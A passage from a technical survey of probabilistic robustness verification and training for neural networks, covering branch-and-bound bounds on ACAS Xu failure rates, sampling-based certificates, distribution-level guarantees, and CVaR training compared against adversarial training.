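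Boetius and colleagues ran all their tests on a desktop computer without a GPU. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that choose steering commands to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding.

| Task | Inputs that vary | Network | Boetius and colleagues | Earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of an income classifier | 2–3 | 1 layer of 1 or 2 units | Median 4 seconds | FairSquare: median 44 seconds |
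| ACAS Xu, robustness around 25 inputs | 2 of 5 | 6 layers of 50 units | Mean 21 seconds | SpaceScanner: mean 33 minutes |
| ACAS Xu, share of inputs that break a safety rule | 5 | 6 layers of 50 units | Limits less than 0.7 points apart after 1 hour | ProVe_SLR: exact answer in 4.5 to 12 hours |
| Fairness on US census data | 7 | 1 layer of 10 units | Under 30 minutes | None |
| Fairness on US census data | 8 | 1 layer of 10 units | No answer within 1 hour | None |

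The times for SpaceScanner and ProVe_SLR are the ones their developers reported, using faster computers, so the speed-up is probably larger than it appears. However, the SpaceScanner comparison used different reference inputs.

For one ACAS Xu network, the computed bounds on the share of inputs that break the rule were 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, 0.61% and 2.26% after a minute, and 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. The exact share is 1.43%. Testing about 5,500 random inputs would give the same precision as the one-hour bounds at 95% confidence, and a computer can run a network this small that many times in well under a second. The advantage of the slower computation is that its bounds are certain to contain the exact share.

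Progress slows because the undecided boxes lie along the boundary between safe and failing inputs. In the example with two inputs, each further round of cuts halves the gap between the limits and doubles the number of undecided squares. With d inputs that all affect the output, halving the gap takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, or 16 times as many for five inputs and 128 times as many for eight.

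By this rule, 60 times as much computation on five inputs should shrink the gap about 2.8-fold. Between one minute and one hour, the gap shrank 2.6-fold on two of the three networks that Boetius and colleagues report in detail, and sevenfold on the third, where violations were rarest.

Network size mattered much less. With four census inputs, the run time barely changed when the layer grew from 10 units to 10,000. But the larger networks were no better at the task, so their boundaries may have been just as simple. On a task that needs a large network, the boundary would probably be more complicated and the algorithm slower.

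### Why counting failures is harder than finding one

In the example with two inputs, a single run at the corner (1, 1) proves that failures exist, but computing how common they are requires accounting for the entire square. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) argue that a yes-or-no verdict gives too little information to someone choosing between models or improving one. They define the problem of counting the inputs that violate a safety property. If all inputs are equally likely, dividing this count by the total number of inputs gives the failure probability.

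They prove that the problem is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where each proposed solution can be checked quickly. A fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, including counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. That count also shows whether the formula has any solutions, so counting is at least as hard as the search problem that already makes worst-case verification hard.

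Counting solutions is widely believed to be much harder than finding one. For example, a puzzle might consist of conditions of the form "A or B must be true", where each variable is either true or false. Setting every variable to true solves the puzzle, but nobody knows a fast way to count all the solutions.

Counting is a special case of bounding a probability, so bounding is at least as hard. Marzari and colleagues offer an exact method and a randomized one that needs much less computation, but whose bound on the count holds only with a stated probability. On the ACAS Xu network above, a later randomized tool, ε-ProVe, took 65 seconds to give an upper limit of 3.61% at 99.9% confidence. After ten seconds, branch and bound had a limit of 2.92% that holds with certainty. On the network with the rarest violations, ε-ProVe's limit was tighter until some time after the first minute.

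### Cutting in better places

Cutting along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs can reduce the number of boxes to check. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample inputs, keep mostly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fit a decision tree to them, using its branches as the cuts. CROWN still checks every box, so a misleading sample can slow the method but cannot make the result wrong. They report speed-ups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound, on benchmarks that include ACAS Xu and a controller for landing a rocket.

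Photographs have too many inputs for this to be enough. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) instead split on the sign of each hidden unit's input, as the best worst-case verifiers do. They report better results than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and on benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition.

The pieces are no longer boxes, and Boetius and colleagues, who considered this approach promising, noted that finding the probability of such regions takes a lot of computation. Wang and Tsiotras need the probability that many linear inequalities all hold. They call this easy for Gaussian noise, but no general formula exists for a large number of inequalities, and standard software estimates the probability numerically, often with random points. For other distributions, they suggest integration or Monte Carlo sampling. If a program samples at this step, the bound is no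 longer certain.

### Going back to samples

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, give up certainty in exchange for scale. They look for the largest value t such that the lead m(δ) is at least t for a share 1 − ρ of perturbations. Since this is hard to solve exactly, they draw n perturbations and require m(δ) ≥ t only for those. The solution is simply the smallest lead in the sample. If it is not negative and

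n ≥ (2/ρ)·(ln(1/α) + 1),

then the rival wins on at most a share ρ of perturbations, with confidence 1 − α. At ρ = 0.001 and α = 10⁻⁵, this takes about 25,000 runs. A smallest lead of zero or more means that no sampled perturbation failed, so the ordinary rule for clean runs applies too, and it needs only about 11,500. The optimization adds an estimate of how large the lead usually stays.

The same method works for any network and any noise distribution, including correlated noise. In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (2020), Anderson and Sojoudi extend it to find a region that contains the network's output with high probability, while also checking that the output is safe.

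They compared their certified radii with PROVEN's on MNIST networks, each time against one randomly chosen rival class. At ρ = 0.001, their average radius on the network with three layers of 1,024 units was 0.645, compared with 0.035 for PROVEN. With four layers, the radii were 0.569 and 0.013, a 44-fold difference. Sampling was slower at this tolerance, taking about nine minutes on the four-layer network, while PROVEN took about one.

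Anderson and Sojoudi attribute the gap to PROVEN's linear functions. They tested this on linear classifiers, for which the linear functions are exact, and the gap fell to a factor of about 1.6. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which must hold even for noise that always takes its most extreme values.

### Where the certainty runs out

PROVEN is fast enough for larger networks because it needs little more computation than a worst-case certificate, but the radii it certifies for them are very small. Its certified radius was 76% larger than the worst-case radius for a network with two layers of 1,024 units, and 34% larger for one with four. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, it was 11% larger, at 0.0021, which is about half of one colour level.

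Cutting the inputs fails instead because the number of boxes grows too quickly with the number of inputs. With eight inputs, the computation already took more than an hour on a network of ten units. By the rule above, halving the gap for a CIFAR-10 image could take 2^3071 times as many boxes. Cutting on hidden units avoids this dependence on the number of inputs, but k uncertain units can still produce up to 2^k cases.

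A language model has billions of weights in dozens of layers, and each layer makes the linear bounds looser. None of the results described here covers a network close to that size. An outside tester often can't see a commercial model's weights either, which rules out all of these methods except Anderson and Sojoudi's. A tester who wants an upper limit on a large model's failure probability therefore has to sample, and accept a limit that holds only at a chosen confidence level.

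## Certifying robustness for most inputs of a distribution

An upper bound on the failure probability p(x) applies only to the single input x. To certify a network for the inputs it will receive in use, a tester draws a sample from the input distribution D, assesses each input, and infers what share of inputs from D would pass the same assessment. The tester can assess each input with a worst-case verifier, an attack, or a few thousand noisy copies.

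### Three numbers in one certificate

A certificate of this kind contains a tolerance ρ around each input, a share η of inputs that may exceed that tolerance, and a confidence level 1 − α for the procedure as a whole:

with confidence 1 − α: Pr_{x∼D}[p(x) > ρ] ≤ η.

This is a lower limit on quantile accuracy, since it means that ProbAcc(ρ) is at least 1 − η.

With ρ = 0.001, η = 1% and 95% confidence, the tester runs the network on 2,995 random perturbations of each of 314 photographs, about 940,000 runs in total, and issues the certificate only if no perturbation changes a label. A photograph with p(x) above 0.001 passes at most 5% of the time. If more than 1% of photographs had p(x) that high, a random photograph would pass with probability at most 1 − 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.9905, and all 314 would pass less than 5% of the time. The table shows the effect of making ρ, η or the confidence level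 stricter.

| Tolerance ρ | Share η | Confidence | Photographs | Runs in total | Failures allowed per million perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 95% | 314 | 0.94 million | 11,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 95% | 314 | 9.4 million | 10,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 95% | 3,152 | 9.4 million | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 99.9% | 724 | 2.2 million | 11,000 |

The last column is η + (1 − η)ρ, because the exempted fraction η of inputs may fail every time and the rest may fail at a rate up to the tolerance ρ. Here most of the total comes from η. Making the tolerance ten times stricter takes ten times as many runs and removes only 8% of the permitted failures, while using the same number of runs to reduce η removes more than 80%. A certificate with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ that exempts 1% of inputs still allows ten thousand failures per million.

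The confidence level does not enter that column, because a certificate that happens to be false puts no limit on the failures.

A tester can also reduce the number of runs by using more photographs. If 300,000 photographs are each perturbed once and no prediction changes, this shows that the average failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of inputs can then have a failure probability above 0.001. This takes a third as many runs as the previous method but nearly a thousand times as many photographs, far more than the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set.

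The test is strict. A network that is badly fragile on 0.5% of inputs meets the requirement but passes only about one time in five. Allowing a few photographs to fail makes the test fairer but requires a larger sample.

### Pairs of inputs: an algorithm and its successor

The pairwise definition of Mangal and colleagues has no separate tolerance around each input. Its η is the share of close pairs on which the scores are allowed to change too steeply. In 2019 they proposed to check whether a model meets this definition as follows.

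1. Build the two-copy network, so that one input to the larger network is a pair (x, x′).
2. Write down the condition for a violation, which is that the two lists of scores lie more than k·‖x′ − x‖ apart.
3. Work backwards through the layers by abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces a complicated set with a simpler one that contains it. This produces a collection of polyhedra (flat-sided regions) that together contain every violating pair.
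4. Draw pairs from inside each polyhedron, reject those more than ε apart, and check which of the rest really violate the condition. Weight each violation by how likely the pair is under D.
5. Add up the results and accept the network if the total is at most η.

Step 4 is importance sampling, which draws pairs from the region where violations can occur and then corrects the estimate for sampling only there. Suppose violating pairs have probability 10⁻⁶ and the polyhedra around them have probability 10⁻⁵. About one in ten pairs drawn inside the polyhedra is then a violation, so 1,000 draws yield about 100 violations. Sampling from D directly would take about 100 million draws to yield as many. The more tightly the polyhedra fit around the violations, the fewer draws are needed.

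The definition concerns the share of close pairs that are violations, but the published algorithm never divides by the probability that a pair is close. If its total counts only pairs that are both close and violating, that total can't exceed the probability of a close pair, which is tiny for images, so a network could fail on every close pair and still pass. The algorithm also relies on sampling but returns only yes or no, without a confidence level.

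The 2019 paper contains no experiments. In the 2020 follow-up on probabilistic Lipschitzness, Mangal and colleagues report that they never implemented the algorithm. They explain that it would scale badly because the number of polyhedra grows exponentially with the number of output scores, and grows further as the analysis moves back through the layers.

The follow-up instead works forwards from the inputs of D, a generative model that turns 100 independent normal random numbers into an image. Its algorithm, PROLIP, takes a box of values for those numbers and computes an image box that contains every image the generator can make from them. It then computes an upper limit on how steeply the classifier's scores can change inside the image box. If that limit is at most k and all the images in the box lie within ε of each other, no pair of images generated from the input box violates the condition,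 so the probability of drawing such a pair counts towards the proof. PROLIP can compute this probability with a simple formula because the random numbers are normal and their region is a box. Mangal and colleagues prove that these bounds are correct.

They tested boxes extending 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 on either side of a random centre. For an MNIST classifier, the upper limit on steepness was between 11 and 18 in the smallest boxes and 115 in both larger sizes. It stopped growing because the image box already covered every possible image, so 115 applies to the whole classifier. For a large CIFAR-10 classifier, the limit was about 8 × 10¹⁴, which is too high to be useful, although they describe their limits as comparable to those of other methods at the time.

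The deeper problem is that boxes small enough to be useful contain almost none of the probability. A box that extends 0.001 either side of its centre in all 100 numbers contains less than 10⁻³⁰⁹ of the probability, and even at that size the analysis of the MNIST generator lost all information about the image. No computer could check enough boxes to cover most pairs. Mangal and colleagues only sketched the search that would pick the boxes, and they call this choice an open problem. Their experiments measured run times and steepness limits, so neither paper contains a proof of the property for an actual network.

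### gRoMA's score for each class

Levy and colleagues gave up certainty so that their method, gRoMA, could handle a realistic network. For each class, gRoMA draws labelled images, skips any that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest to estimate how often a random perturbation is harmless, and averages the estimates. They tested it on a DenseNet with about 800,000 parameters and 93.7% test accuracy. For every class, the run took less than 21 minutes and the average was above 99.5%.

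The error bound that comes with these scores is weaker than it looks. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that the averaged values can never cross. Robustness scores always lie between 0 and 1, but with those limits and a sample of 100 images, the inequality's cap on the probability of a five-point error is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Levy and colleagues instead set the limits at five standard deviations of the observed scores on either side of the mean, though scores could fall outside them. They calculated that the chance of an error above five points was less than 0.16% for ships, the worst class, and below 0.0005% for airplanes and four other classes.

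The calculation assumes that scores vary as widely across the whole class as they do in the sample. Suppose 5.5% of airplane images had a score of zero and the rest scored 99.9%. The true average would be about 94.4%, but a sample of 100 would contain no zero-scoring images about 0.35% of the time, giving an estimate of 99.9%. That is 700 times the stated probability of an error this large. Without the assumption, about 740 images per class would give a five-point margin at 95% confidence, provided RoMA's score for each image is correct.

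### Robustness risk, and why it is rarely zero

In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) define the robustness risk as the probability that an input drawn from D has an adversarial example within ε. If adversarial examples are judged against the true label of x, the risk is the ordinary error rate plus the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies within ε of the decision boundary. It is therefore zero only if the network makes no mistakes and D puts no inputs within ε of the boundary. If adversarial examples are judged against the network's own prediction, the risk is the probability that an input lies within ε of the boundary, whether or not it is classified correctly.

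Because inputs near the decision boundary are not robust, *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) restricts the requirement to inputs on which the winning class leads by a set amount. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that no non-constant classifier is globally robust, but the risk can still be zero, because the inputs on which robustness fails may have zero probability under D. This could happen if the classes were more than 2ε apart and the boundary ran down the middle of the gap.

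For ordinary networks, Li and colleagues consider requiring zero failures impractical, so they relax the requirement in two ways. An input counts as a failure only if its failure probability exceeds ρ, and the share of failures may exceed the best attainable risk by an acceptable error, which corresponds to η. They plot the share of inputs that pass against ρ as a cumulative robustness curve. When predictions are compared with the true label, this curve gives the quantile accuracy at each tolerance ρ.

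### Assessing many inputs cheaply

By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the share of robust inputs to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 inputs. Each input's failure probability also has to be estimated, which plain sampling can't do if the tolerance is 10⁻¹⁰. Multi-level splitting can, but it took about 104 seconds per input in Li and colleagues' tests. At that rate, 18,400 inputs would take 22 days.

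Their algorithm, ACE, runs splitting on only a few inputs and uses those to correct a quick estimate for all the others.

1. Draw N inputs from D.
2. Run 200 random perturbations of each input and record the mean and standard deviation of the margin score, which is positive when a rival class wins.
3. Treat the margin scores as normally distributed and calculate how often they would exceed zero.
4. Run splitting on a small subset of the inputs.
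5. On that subset, fit a straight line between the logarithms of the quick estimates and those of the splitting estimates.
6. Use the line to correct the quick estimates for the remaining inputs, then calculate the share of inputs below each tolerance.

The normal assumption is reasonable for small radii, where the score is nearly a weighted sum of many independent changes, as in a linear classifier. Li and colleagues found that the assumption became less reliable as the radius grew.

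For D they used a probabilistic program that composes handwritten characters from random strokes, and they tested a network that classifies characters into 50 classes. The table gives the percentage of inputs that pass at three tolerances, with the standard deviation over 30 repetitions.

| Method | Inputs (of which by splitting) | Seconds | ρ = 10⁻⁵ | ρ = 10⁻¹⁰ | ρ = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
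| Plain Monte Carlo | 25 (0) | 7,357 | 96.7 ± 4.5 | none found | none found |
| Splitting only | 70 (70) | 7,262 | 94.9 ± 2.7 | 87.6 ± 3.5 | 76.4 ± 4.7 |
| ACE, small | 100 (20) | 2,173 | 95.2 ± 2.4 | 86.7 ± 4.4 | 74.0 ± 6.7 |
| ACE, large | 800 (60) | 6,878 | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 86.4 ± 0.9 | 73.5 ± 2.8 |

("None found" means that plain sampling found no failures at that tolerance.)

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the small version of ACE matched the consistency of splitting alone in less than a third of the time. The large version took slightly less time than splitting alone and reduced the standard deviation nearly sevenfold. Each additional input added about half a second, so 18,400 inputs would take about four and a half hours.

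Li and colleagues treat a smaller standard deviation as greater accuracy because they consider all the methods unbiased. But a fitted line can be wrong in the same direction every time. At 10⁻¹⁵, the large version of ACE averaged 2.9 points below splitting, about three times what chance would explain, so the line probably introduces some bias there. Splitting is also an imperfect reference, because Li and colleagues moved each copy only ten times per level, while Webb and colleagues used at least 100 moves.

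Hoeffding's inequality also accounts only for the error from randomly sampling inputs. With 800 inputs, its margin at 95% confidence is 4.8 points, and errors in the individual inputs' failure probabilities add to that margin.

### A certificate for confident predictions

Athavale and colleagues required robustness only where the network is confident. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) turn this requirement into a sampling procedure. For each input, they record the network's confidence, defined as its highest class probability, and the distance to the nearest point with a different label. They get the distance from a local robustness checker, which can be a verifier or an attack.

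A counterexample to the pair (ε, κ) is an input with prediction confidence of at least κ and a distance below ε. The procedure draws a sample large enough to be a ν-net, which contains at least one point from every region of a certain kind whose probability exceeds ν. (The usual name is ε-net, but ε is already used here for distance.) If the sample is a net and contains no counterexample, then the probability of a counterexample is at most ν, since the sample would otherwise contain one.

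They prove the following. Choose ν, α and a share p_min, all below one half, and draw s independent inputs from D, with

s ≥ (2/(ν·ln 2)) · [ ln(2/α) + 2·ln(2s) − ln(1 − exp(−sν/8)) ].

Then, with probability at least 1 − α, every radius ε and every κ up to a ceiling κ_max satisfy this rule: if the sample contains no counterexample to (ε, κ),

Pr_{x∼D}[ distance < ε given confidence ≥ κ ] < ν/p_min.

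The upper limit κ_max comes from the sample and ensures that the model's confidence exceeds κ_max on at least a share p_min of all inputs. Without this limit, the requirement would hold trivially if κ were higher than the model's confidence on every input.

For ν = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and α = 0.01, the sample size is 989,534, and at most 1% of the inputs whose confidence reaches any permitted κ fall short of the radius. The tolerance is zero if the checker is exact, η is 1% of the confident inputs, and the confidence level is 99%. The 1% bound is the worst case, when only one input in a hundred reaches κ. If half of all inputs reach κ, at most 0.02% of those fall short.

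If the tester fixed a single pair (ε, κ) in advance, about 53,000 clean inputs would bound the probability of a counterexample just as tightly. The guarantee needs the larger sample to hold for every pair at once, which lets the tester look at the data before choosing one.

### Why the size of the image drops out

The formula for s doesn't include the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network. Every input, however large, becomes one point in a two-dimensional plot of confidence and distance, and the counterexamples to (ε, κ) are the points with confidence above κ and distance below ε.

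There are infinitely many such corners, but they can separate a finite sample in only a limited number of ways. Among any three points, a corner that contains the least confident point and the one with the greatest distance must also contain the third. So corners can pick out every subset of some pairs of points, but never every subset of three points. This means that corners have a VC dimension of 2, which is the 2 in front of ln(2s). The proof then has to rule out at most (2s)² different corners instead of infinitely many.

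The computing time depends on the image and the network. On one desktop computer, checking the 989,534 images took 12 seconds for a small digit network without adversarial training, and about five hours for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 9.5 million parameters.

### What the experiments tested

Blohm and colleagues certified 40 networks in 230 runs and compared each certificate with 10,000 test images that the procedure had not used. In 211 runs, the test images were consistent with the certificate at every κ. At a 99% confidence level, at most two or three of the 230 certificates should be false, but 19 looked false. Some of the 19 may look false only because of noise in the comparison. At the highest permitted κ, only about 100 test images remain, so two non-robust images are enough to push the non-robust share above 1%.

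They attribute most of the discrepancies to differences between the data they sampled and the test data, and leave out the two groups of runs that account for 14 of the 19 discrepancies. This leaves 5 in 180, which is closer to the expected rate, but excluding the worst groups after seeing the results makes the agreement look better than it was.

The sampled inputs were not independent draws from D. No collection of real photographs was large enough, so the samples were made by adding Gaussian noise to photographs held out from training. For CIFAR-10, this meant about 99 noisy copies of each of 10,000 photographs. If only the photographs count as independent, the formula supports a weaker guarantee, with ν of about 0.007, which is 70 times the 0.0001 used.

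They also prove a bound for when the sample comes from a distribution other than D. If no event's probability differs by more than Λ between the two distributions, the bound becomes (ν + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the settings above, a Λ of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### When the checker is only an attack

For the CIFAR-10 networks, the checker was projected gradient descent. This attack can miss the nearest adversarial example, so the distance it returns is an upper bound on the true distance. The theorem still holds for the distance the attack returns, so the certificate bounds how often this attack would succeed within ε on confident inputs. A stronger attack may succeed far more often. The comparison with test images can't show whether one would, because Blohm and colleagues measured those images with the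 same attack.

They also used auto_LiRPA, a verifier that computes bounds in the same way as CROWN. Its distances are lower limits, so a certificate based on them also holds for the true distances, though the certified radius may be much smaller than necessary. The verifier also takes longer, so they settled for 31,635 images and a 5% limit. An MNIST network with 1.7 million parameters still took about four hours. They report no verifier-based certificates for their CIFAR-10 networks.

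### What one new input inherits

Blohm and colleagues build a table that gives a radius for a new image based on its prediction confidence. For each confidence κ, the table lists the smallest distance among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence. The probability that a random new input has a distance smaller than its listed radius is below ν times the number of steps in the table. For the largest table in their experiments, which had 60 steps, this bound is 0.6%.

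This guarantee applies to inputs drawn at random, not to any particular image. If fewer than one input in 10,000 falls within a narrow range of confidence, every image in that range could be non-robust without violating the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this a marginal guarantee and uses the same kind for another purpose. It replaces a certificate with a proxy that takes less computation, and limits how often the proxy accepts a non-robust input, averaged over future data. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, certifies a radius for each image it is run on.

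### The distribution behind the sample

Each of these methods assumes that future inputs come from the distribution the tester sampled, and those that generalise from a finite sample also assume that the draws were independent. The studies represented that distribution with a generator network, a program that writes characters, images selected by hand, and noisy copies of old photographs. Mangal and colleagues expect that the true distribution will often be unknown, and suggest that a proof for some standard distribution still provides useful information about the network in such cases. That may be so, but η is then a share of the standard distribution, not of the inputs the network will receive.

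The confidence level doesn't protect against an error in D, because it accounts only for bad luck in sampling. If the inputs have drifted or an attacker now chooses them, a larger sample from the wrong distribution makes α smaller but doesn't reduce that error.

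## Training models to withstand most perturbations

A developer whose network fails one of these assessments can retrain it with a different method. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss, a number that measures the error on each labelled image. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true label. This loss is near 0 when the network is confident and right, and it rises without limit as the true label's probability falls towards 0.

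Training methods differ in which version of the image they use to compute the loss. Ordinary training uses the unperturbed image, and noise training adds a random perturbation drawn from the distribution r. Adversarial training adds the worst perturbation that a search can find, which protects against attackers but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Robey and colleagues looked for a method that would train models to withstand most perturbations while losing less of that accuracy.

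### An objective that ignores the worst few perturbations

Gradient descent can't maximise quantile accuracy directly. The share of inputs that pass stays constant under almost every tiny change of the weights and then jumps, so it gives the search no slope to follow. Robey and colleagues therefore apply the same idea to the loss. Let ℓ(x + δ, y) be the loss on image x, with true label y, after the perturbation δ, and define

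u_ρ(x, y) = the smallest u for which Pr_{δ∼r}[ ℓ(x + δ, y) > u ] ≤ ρ.

The objective is to find the weights θ that minimize the average of u_ρ(x, y) over D. At ρ = 0.01, the network has to do well on 99% of the perturbations of each image, and its performance on the other 1% doesn't matter. At ρ = 1/2, the objective uses the median loss. Robey and colleagues equate the median with the average whenever r is symmetric, but the distribution of losses would also have to be symmetric, which it rarely is.

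The objective gives the unperturbed image no more weight than any other point in the ball, so a model can satisfy it and still misclassify unperturbed images. Suppose an input is a single number, the perturbation r is uniform between −1 and 1, and the true label is "frog" everywhere. A classifier returns "truck" on stripes of width 0.2, with one stripe every 2 units. Every window of width 2 then contains 0.2 of stripe, so p(x) = 0.1 for every input. At ρ = 0.1 this classifier is perfectly robust, yet it mislabels 10% of unperturbed inputs. Bungert and colleagues identified geometric defects in the original objective and proposed to repair them with a penalty based on a probabilistic version of the decision boundary's length.

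### Training on the worst fraction of the copies

The threshold u_ρ is also hard to minimise. Suppose ρ = 0.2, and eight of ten noisy copies of an image have a loss of 0.1 while the other two have losses of 1 and 3. Two of the ten copies may exceed the threshold, so u_ρ is 0.1, and the two copies with higher losses have no influence on training.

Robey and colleagues replace u_ρ with CVaR, which here is the average of the two worst losses, 1 and 3, or 2. Lowering CVaR also lowers a ceiling on u_ρ, although the example shows that the ceiling can be far too high. Its advantage is a formula that a computer can minimise in small steps:

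CVaR = the minimum over t of ( t + (1/ρ) · E_{δ∼r}[ max(0, ℓ(x + δ, y) − t) ] ).

In the example, t = 0.1 gives 0.1 + 5 × (0.09 + 0.29) = 2, as it should. The training algorithm alternates between finding t and improving the network:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and give each one a threshold t.
2. Draw M random perturbations of each image from r and compute the loss on every copy.
3. For each image, compute g = 1 − (share of copies with loss at least t)/ρ, and move t a small step in the direction opposite to g.
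4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Add up max(0, loss − t) over all the copies and change the weights θ by one gradient step to reduce the total.
6. Go on to the next batch, and stop when the network no longer improves.

Step 3 adjusts the threshold t until about a fraction ρ of the copies have a loss above it. If more do, g is negative and t rises; if fewer do, t falls. In step 5, copies with a loss below t contribute nothing, so the network learns only from the random perturbations it currently handles worst.

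Finding t is a convex problem for any network, so small steps can't get stuck in a poor solution, as they can in the search for a worst perturbation. But the copies are random draws from r, so CVaR training at a practical tolerance rarely exposes the network to the perturbations an attacker would choose.

### How much accuracy the requirement costs in theory

Robey and colleagues prove that, in one simple setting, requiring probabilistic robustness adds little error when inputs have many dimensions. The inputs of two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction, centred on μ and −μ. The classifier is linear, and the perturbations are uniform in a Euclidean ball whose radius ε is smaller than the length of μ. The proof compares the lowest error achievable under the robustness requirement with the lowest achievable on unperturbed inputs. For any fixed tolerance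 ρ between 0 and 1/2, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the input dimension d grows, but at ρ = 0 it does not shrink.

When the classes are equally common with a spread of 1, μ has length 2 and ε = 1, the best linear classifier misclassifies 2.3% of unperturbed inputs. To withstand every perturbation, an input must lie at least 1 from the boundary on the correct side, and 15.9% of inputs don't. At a tolerance of 0.01, an input only has to be far enough from the boundary that 99% of random perturbations don't carry it across. In 30 dimensions that distance is 0.40, and about 5.5% of inputs fail the requirement. In 3,072 dimensions it is 0.042, and 2.5% fail.

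When the two classes are equally common, the same linear classifier is best in all three cases. A developer therefore loses no ordinary accuracy by requiring worst-case robustness, although the classifier can't meet that requirement on as many inputs. When one class is more common, the best classifiers differ.

The theorem depends on the choice of norm. In a Euclidean ball of fixed radius, the noise on each coordinate shrinks as d grows, so the loss of accuracy vanishes. Under the maximum norm, which Robey and colleagues use in their experiments, the typical shift of a linear classifier's score doesn't shrink with d. The 1/√d rate therefore doesn't carry over, although the shift is still small at ε = 8/255.

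They also prove that a nonzero tolerance can reduce the amount of training data needed. If r has a density and covers every permitted perturbation, then for any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2 there is a set of classifiers for which learning at tolerance 0 takes on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples. For the same set, learning at any tolerance from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀ takes a constant number, as ordinary learning does.

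The theorem's reduction in data is large only when the tolerance ρ₀ is far too small to matter. Even when ρ₀ is one in a million, log₂(1/ρ₀) is only 20. The set of classifiers also has to be built to suit ρ₀, so the theorem doesn't show that a given type of network needs less data.

### Classifiers that no sample can tell apart

For every tolerance ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) constructs a set of classifiers that no proper learning rule can learn with that tolerance. A proper rule must return a member of the set it started from, as when training chooses the weights of a network with a fixed design. Each constructed set has VC dimension at most 1, so it is easy to learn when robustness is not required.

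The construction uses well-separated inputs, all with true label 1, each surrounded by its own ball of perturbations. In every ball, all the classifiers return 0 on the same patch, which has probability exactly ρ, the highest failure probability allowed. In some of the balls, each classifier also returns 0 on a tiny sliver that no other classifier shares, which pushes its failure probability there just above ρ. The classifiers therefore make nearly identical predictions but violate the requirement on different sets of inputs.

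Raman and colleagues take 3m inputs and keep only the classifiers that fail on exactly m of them. Training and test inputs then come from a group on which one of these classifiers never fails. The learner sees m examples. Many classifiers pass on all of them, and the learner can't tell from them which classifiers fail on the other inputs. With probability at least 1/7, it picks a classifier that fails on more than an eighth of the inputs. Since m can be any number, no amount of data is always enough.

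This doesn't contradict Robey and colleagues, who claimed only that easy cases exist. The obstacle is also artificial, because it disappears if the learning rule may return classifiers outside the set. One such classifier always returns 1 and would be perfectly robust on these inputs.

Proper learning becomes possible if the comparison is slightly more generous to the learner. Raman and colleagues judge the learner at tolerance ρ against the best classifier at a stricter tolerance ρ*. The learner minimises the average over the training inputs of

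min(1, max(0, (p(x) − ρ*)/(ρ − ρ*))),

which rises gradually from 0 to 1 between the two tolerances instead of jumping. The number of examples grows in proportion to the VC dimension and to 1/(ρ − ρ*)², apart from logarithms.

With ρ* = 0, this loss is min(1, p(x)/ρ), the CVaR formula for right-or-wrong losses. The theorem therefore covers an idealised form of CVaR training and guarantees a result nearly as good as the best classifier's at tolerance zero. This guarantee is modest because the factor 1/ρ² is 10,000 at ρ = 0.01, and because even the best known networks have adversarial examples for a large share of CIFAR-10 photographs at the usual radius. Practical training also differs from the idealised form, since it uses the cross-entropy loss and finds only an approximate minimum.

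Adversarial training tries to minimise the worst-case loss. As a corollary, if some classifier in the set has no adversarial examples on any input from D, minimising this loss on a large enough sample also gives probabilistic robustness for every distribution over the permitted perturbations. No known network meets this condition on photographs, but the corollary is a reason to expect adversarial training to also help against random noise.

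### Two studies with opposite rankings

On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues reached a quantile accuracy of 88.55% at ρ = 0.01 with CVaR training. Standard adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) reached 82.32%, and the best of their nine other methods reached 82.90%. The CVaR network was 93.82% accurate on unperturbed photographs, half a point below the ordinary network. On photographs of house numbers, CVaR training reached a quantile accuracy of 91.74% at the same ρ, compared with 89.92% for the next best method. On MNIST digits, almost every method was above 96%, and CVaR training led by 0.2 points.

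These gains did not carry over to attacks. On CIFAR-10, the CVaR network correctly classified 0.71% of images under a PGD attack, slightly less than the ordinary network and far less than the adversarially trained network, which reached 47.07%. Training with lower tolerances raised accuracy under attack but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images.

Three years later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, came to the opposite conclusion about random perturbations. They trained 229 models with 13 methods, on seven datasets and ten network designs, and found that adversarial training usually beat the methods designed for probabilistic robustness on both measures. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.03, PGD training reached a quantile accuracy of 98.01% at ρ = 0.01, compared with 92.56% for CVaR training. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need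 for separate training methods for probabilistic robustness.

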